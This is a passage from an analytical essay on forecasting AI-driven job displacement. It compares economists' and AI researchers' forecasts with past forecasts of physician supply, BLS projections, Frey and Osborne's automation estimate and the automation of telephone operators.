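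Respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about the economy in the table would be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents mostly interpreted the scenarios in similar ways in their written explanations.

### What each group may overlook

AI researchers know what their systems can do, but may know little about the jobs those systems are expected to replace. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the best-known example, and most of the raters behind the 2023 exposure scores also knew little about the jobs they rated. Researchers may also underestimate how long firms take to reorganise work. The economists in the survey cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show their full effect on productivity.

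That does not make AI experts as a group alarmists. Those in the survey gave much the same forecasts as economists for 2030, and differed clearly only about a distant future with very capable AI. Some also have evidence that economists lack, because they work with models before public release.

Economists are more likely to underestimate how quickly AI will improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much this matters. In its experiments, each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for professional tasks by about 8 per cent. It then projected ten years of such progress:

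*19.9% of tasks × 175.1% higher productivity × 57% labour share = about 20% higher productivity overall*

Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 0.7 per cent over a decade. The calculation gives a higher figure partly because it assumes that AI will be profitable for every exposed task, whereas Acemoglu assumed this for only about a quarter. It also exaggerates the gain. If workers become 175 per cent more productive, each task takes 64 per cent less time, and using that saving gives about 7 per cent, which is still ten times Acemoglu's figure. The calculation also assumes that the structure of tasks stays the same, so it corrects a likely blind spot of economists but keeps one that is common among AI researchers.

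AI has already advanced faster than some experts forecast. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. It did so in July 2025. The slow scenario in the 2026 survey may be going out of date quickly too. By late 2026 AI agents were regularly completing software work that takes a skilled person a full day, though the scenario also covered robots and other abilities.

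AI researchers have also been too cautious. In a survey of 2,778 of them published in 2024, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. GMENAC's doctors likewise failed to foresee important changes in their own field.

In February 2026 a separate expert panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had. Its economic forecasts were nearly the same as theirs. That is reasonable if adoption is the main obstacle, but it would also happen if experts were slow to work out what faster progress implied for jobs.

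According to Chicago Booth Review, most economists in the Clark Center's May 2026 poll were uncertain about unemployment, but more than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers within ten years.

### What scored forecasts could show

Nobody could check GMENAC's central estimate against the outcome, because no later count could show how much care patients ought to have received in 1990. Employment forecasts can be checked this way. *The Use of the Delphi Procedures in Manpower Forecasting* (1972) compared staffing forecasts for a large retailer, made by a Delphi panel and by statistical models, with the company's actual experience.

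The 2026 survey lets judges score beliefs about AI separately from beliefs about the economy. After 2030, they could decide which scenario best described AI's abilities, then compare the economic forecasts for that scenario with what happened. An economist might have underestimated AI but correctly predicted how such capable AI would affect growth, while an AI researcher might have predicted AI's abilities correctly but misjudged their effect on growth. Forecasts for the other two scenarios would remain untested.

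A single outcome would be weak evidence of which group forecasts better. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, the economists' average probabilities would have a Brier score, summed over the three scenarios, of 1.11 and the superforecasters' would have 1.15, both poor. If progress is moderate, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.55.

Forecasters would learn more from many questions that can be scored sooner. Economists in the survey expected generative AI to assist with 10.1 per cent of working hours in 2030, or 24.2 per cent if progress was rapid. The surveys Meng and Chen used put the share at 4.1 to 6.3 per cent by mid-2026. Researchers could ask for a new forecast of that share every year and score it a year later, provided they kept measuring it the same way.

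## How far medicine's record applies to AI

The history of physician forecasting invites a simple argument about AI:

1. Forecasts of a surplus of doctors failed.
2. Forecasts of AI displacement use the same methods.
3. Therefore AI will not displace many workers.

The forecasts of a physician surplus were wrong, at least when judged by employment. AI forecasts use only some of the same methods. Exposure scores start from lists of tasks, as GMENAC did, but the BLS works largely from economic trends, and Korinek and colleagues allow for customers buying more when prices fall. Even if every AI forecaster had copied GMENAC, it would not follow that they overestimate job losses, because a poor method can err in either direction. Physician forecasters made both errors. GMENAC greatly underestimated how many doctors would find work, while Cooper probably overestimated the shortage of the 2020s.

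But a particular flaw can push a forecast in a predictable direction. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people, and a forecaster expects demand to stay the same and AI to do 20 per cent of the work, leaving 80 jobs. If demand instead grows by a quarter, employers still need 100 people, and the forecast overstated the job losses. If AI also does half the work rather than 20 per cent, employers need only about 62 people, and the forecast understated the losses. Exposure scores from 2023 leave out both the growth in demand and the improvement in AI since then.

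A bad method is a reason to disregard a forecast, but it is not evidence for the opposite forecast. Anyone who expects little displacement needs separate evidence, such as how often occupations have shrunk in the past.

### Protections that most workers lack

Doctors are also an unusual occupation to generalise from. The table shows what each difference suggests for workers without a doctor's advantages.

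| Difference | How it works in medicine | Displacement in other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The law reserves some work for doctors | More likely |
| Limited training places | Doctors stay scarce and patients wait | More likely |
| Third-party payment | Insurance supports demand but hides price cuts from patients | Could be more or less likely |
| Slow entry and exit | Training takes about a decade and few doctors leave each year | Can happen faster, with fewer layoffs |
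| Power to protect tasks | Doctors' organisations lobby over who may treat patients | More likely |

*Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) shows how scarce doctors remain. Between 1980 and 2025 the American population grew by 50 per cent and the number of people over 64 by 140 per cent, but first-year places in MD-granting medical schools grew by only 34 per cent. The schools had 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025. Patients in 15 large cities waited an average of 31 days for an appointment, up from 21 in 2004, according to a survey by a medical staffing company. Because patients are already waiting, AI could take over some of doctors' work without leaving them short of patients, just as it could take over some of radiologists' work while posts are unfilled, but a call centre that already answers every call has no such unmet demand.

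Insurance has helped keep demand for doctors growing, and most occupations don't have that support. But customers who pay the full price themselves may respond more strongly to a price cut than insured patients do, so AI could create more work in those markets than in medicine.

Staff turnover affects how quickly jobs can disappear. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, cite internal memos from AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, that put turnover among its operators as high as 40 per cent a year. An employer with 100 staff and that turnover who stops hiring would have 60 left after one year and 36 after two, without dismissing anyone. At the 3 per cent attrition typical of doctors, it would have 94 left after two years. Displacement in high-turnover occupations can therefore be fast and fall mainly on people who never get hired.

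Doctors' power over their own tasks has weakened. Gottlieb and Nicholson draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that a large occupation seeking entry barriers meets little resistance when its customers are unorganised. Today the three largest private insurers cover 122 million Americans and have reason to favour cheaper substitutes for doctors, such as nurse practitioners. But doctors still have much more protection than the administrative staff they work with.

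Wachter predicts in *Will The AI Jobpocalypse Hit Healthcare?* that AI will eliminate hundreds of thousands of American healthcare jobs, but very few among doctors and nurses in the next decade. As in radiology, malpractice law and billing rules assume a responsible clinician. California would also have to change its law on nurse-to-patient ratios before hospitals there could replace many nurses. Billing clerks and appointment schedulers have no comparable protection.

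Most occupations with high exposure scores resemble the clerks more than the doctors. Web developers and customer service representatives need no licence, though lawyers do. A reader of *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* objected that many office jobs also exist because law or custom requires a human, so AI threatens a surprisingly narrow set of jobs. The reader did not say how many jobs this covers, and custom protects a job less than a licence does when a competitor can ignore the custom and charge less.

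### When more work stops needing more people

At UCSF Health, where Wachter works, about 100 of the busiest clinicians once had a human scribe who wrote up their appointments. Thousands of its doctors now use an AI scribe instead. Demand for the service grew at least tenfold, but this did not save the human scribes' jobs, because AI did both the original and the additional work.

This possibility is the largest difference between physician forecasting and AI. Trend projections like Cooper's did well in medicine because more care nearly always required more medical workers. If AI does a fixed share of all the work, old and new, and people's own output does not change, the total amount of work must grow to *1 ÷ (1 − AI's share)* times its original size to keep everyone employed:

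| AI's share of the work | Growth in total work needed to keep everyone employed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

Cooper's assumptions implied 35 per cent more doctors per person over twenty years. That growth would offset AI doing 26 per cent of the work. If AI did more than that, the trend projection would be too high, and it could be less accurate than a forecast based on a list of tasks, even though the same method had been more accurate than GMENAC's.

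New kinds of work have also kept people employed after earlier waves of automation. AI threatens this source of jobs too if it can learn the new tasks as quickly as people can. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) identified handling irregular objects, creative work and dealing with people as broad areas where computers were still weak. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, reviews AI's progress in each. In one experiment, people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones. A humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics can walk, grasp objects and recover when it drops one, without separate training for each task. Spotify says most of its developers now review AI-written code instead of writing code themselves, which fits with AI agents' ability to finish a day's software work.

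This evidence is strongest for software. Robots shown in demonstrations are still far from doing a plumber's job, and Spotify's developers still have code to review. But no earlier office technology improved at so many kinds of work at once, so it is less safe than before to assume that displaced workers will have other tasks to move to.

Recent trends may also come from an unusually calm period. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the American labour market was more stable from 1990 to 2017 than at any other time in nearly 150 years. Farming, by contrast, fell from 40 per cent of American jobs at the start of the twentieth century to less than 2 per cent today. A forecaster who extends recent trends assumes that this stability will continue.

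The best argument against a sudden break is that businesses adopt even good technology slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T took nearly a century to automate the connection of telephone calls. Inventors had built mechanical switches by the 1880s, but AT&T began to install them only in the late 1910s. Mechanical switches served 32 per cent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last exchange changed over in 1978. Nearly everything else AT&T did depended on the operators, so replacing them meant redesigning the rest of the business. Preparing each exchange took two or three years and required new telephones, numbers and directories, although the changeover itself took only minutes.

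Firms that want AI to replace staff must also change procedures, software and responsibilities that assume a person is there. But they do not have to put a new machine in every customer's home, so AI should spread faster than dial telephones did. Americans spent 4 to 6 per cent of working hours using generative AI by mid-2026, which is quick adoption by historical standards but far from the shares in the table that would break the link between work and jobs. Slow adoption also only postpones displacement. Most of AT&T's operators eventually lost their jobs, decades after the technology could have replaced them.

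### Official projections for other occupations

The BLS has forecast employment across the whole economy for decades and checks its results. In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, it reported that it was right 86 per cent of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. It put the figure for 2002–12 at 84 per cent. This is an easy test when most occupations grow. Of the 22 major groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for every group would have been right 82 per cent of the time. The BLS expected two groups to shrink, and four did.

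The BLS's estimates of growth were less accurate. The average occupation grew by 12.9 per cent, about twice the projected 6.5 per cent. The BLS also projected 149.1 million wage and salary jobs outside farming, 6 per cent below the actual 158.6 million.

The BLS tests whether its knowledge of particular occupations helps by comparing its projections with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its existing share of jobs. The published errors imply that the BLS placed 9.8 per cent of jobs in the wrong detailed occupation, against 10.6 per cent for the naive model, so studying technology and industries in detail reduced the error by less than one percentage point. The BLS did much better with doctors, nurses and other health practitioners. Its projection of their share of all jobs was wrong by only 0.04 percentage points, against 0.55 for the naive model, so extending trends again worked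 well for this part of medicine.

*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) reviewed 50 years of projections and found that the BLS had predicted broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate with practice. According to the library abstract of *Evaluating the BLS labor force projections to 2000* (Fullerton, 2003), the main error in the projections for 1988 to 2000 was too much caution about how industries would change their mix of occupations, and a forecaster who is too cautious in this way will tend to miss displacement.

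In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a comparison of its projections for 2008 to 2018 with the outcomes for 27 occupations that writers on automation often call vulnerable. These are some of the largest errors:

| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8% | −21% |
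| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| All 27 occupations, including those not shown | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projected total was almost exactly right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual occupations, the BLS got the direction of change right more often than its size, and it badly underestimated the steepest falls. Changes in how the BLS classifies jobs may explain part of the error, particularly in computing, where job titles change quickly.

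The same article gives a rough idea of how often occupations shrink sharply, which the record of physicians' forecasts can't provide. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15 per cent of occupations, accounting for 9 per cent of jobs, shrank at a rate of at least a quarter per decade. Only 3 per cent, accounting for 1 per cent of jobs, shrank by half or more per decade. Before considering anything specific to AI, a forecaster should therefore assume that a steep fall in any given occupation is unlikely but not rare.

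### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

The most famous estimate of automation before ChatGPT, from Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk over "perhaps a decade or two". In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) explain how Frey and Osborne reached that figure.

Machine-learning experts at an Oxford workshop judged whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They said yes for 37, including accountants, whose work involves interviewing staff and giving advice. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating these judgements to nine characteristics of each job, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted everyone in an occupation that scored 0.7 or more as being at high risk. The share of workers at high risk depended heavily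 on that threshold. It would have been 64 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 31 per cent at 0.9.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they suggested that computers would probably replace the highest-scoring occupations relatively soon, so it is fair to check whether those occupations did worse than others.

Coelli and Borland found that employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7 per cent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 11 per cent in the rest, a difference that could have been due to chance. The number of personal care aides, an occupation rated high-risk, nearly doubled. The full range of risk scores predicted growth somewhat better, but it added almost nothing once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether a job was routine, a distinction economists had used for years.

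*Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a correlation of 0.26 between risk scores and job loss from 2013 to 2021, so the scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. Insurance underwriters had the highest risk score, but their number grew by 16 per cent. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020) reports that occupations in Ireland that the experts had called fully automatable shrank by an average of 2 per cent in five years, and almost 40 per cent of them grew.

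The newest test, by Broady and colleagues, covers 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. Without fashion models, whose number more than doubled, the average fall in high-risk occupations would also be about 6 per cent. The pandemic disrupted many of these occupations, so automation may not explain the pattern, but the scores look a little better here than in the earlier tests.

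High-risk occupations may still shrink further before 2033, two decades after Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper. In 2023 Frey and Osborne revisited whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects, Fortune (2023) reported. Their risk scores were also too low for some jobs. Broady and colleagues note that people now use AI heavily for writing, editing and programming, which the 2013 paper had treated as relatively safe.

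### Telephone operators and telemarketers

Task-based forecasts are sometimes right. In the 1910s AT&T's engineers projected that mechanical switching would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent. Feigenbaum and Gross compared smaller American cities before and after they changed to dial telephones, and found that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. They counted this group because AT&T hired few others. They found similar effects in larger cities.

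The engineers had an easier task than GMENAC. Most of an operator's job was connecting local calls, and the machine took over all of that work. AT&T also decided when each exchange would change over. Demand for calls could grow without creating more work for operators, because callers dialled the numbers themselves.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to trace about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next. Ten years later, women who had been over 25 when their city still had operators were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere. Former operators of all ages who had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less. A government survey of 78 displaced operators, published in 1933, found that 18 were back at the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between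 and now earned less.

Younger women who entered the labour market afterwards did better. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead, and their employment rate did not measurably fall, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some loss. The recovery was also weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. Dial telephones eliminated one occupation, which employed about 2 per cent of young working women in the smaller cities, while office work was expanding. AI could affect typists, secretaries and operators at the same time, leaving displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

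Telemarketing employment fell by half between 2008 and 2018. It fell by another 51 per cent between 2019 and 2024, according to Broady and colleagues. The BLS had projected a fall of 14 per cent for the whole decade from 2019 to 2029. The number of switchboard operators, who connect calls within organisations, fell by 47 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Automation probably explains much of this, but companies also moved calls abroad and customers moved online. Employment counts do not show what the former telemarketers did next.

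### The costs of each kind of error

Training too few doctors leaves patients waiting, and the mistake takes a decade or more to correct. Gottlieb and Nicholson report that Congress ended subsidies for medical schools after GMENAC forecast a surplus. The number of MD graduates then stayed roughly constant until the mid-2000s, and the country came to rely more on osteopathic and foreign-trained doctors.

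Training too many doctors is also expensive. In 2020 Medicare paid hospitals an average of about $170,000 for each resident it supported, so an unnecessary three-year residency would have cost about half a million dollars. If the extra doctor then provided unnecessary care, that would add to the cost. Surplus doctors have still found work, but surplus accountants or programmers may not, after spending years and tuition on their training.

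Preparing too late for job loss hurts people who have already built a career. Older telephone operators were still worse off ten years later, even though telephone companies knew the date of each changeover and asked local businesses to find work for displaced operators. An office worker whose employer buys an AI agent may get much less notice. Wachter complains that neither Congress nor the White House is seriously discussing retraining or a guaranteed income.

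Preparing for mass displacement can be worthwhile even if a government thinks it unlikely. If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worth doing if the chance of displacement is above 10 per cent. This favours measures that cost little if the forecast is wrong, such as income support that people receive only if they lose their jobs. Closing training places in occupations exposed to AI is a much riskier precaution, as it would have been for radiology in 2016.
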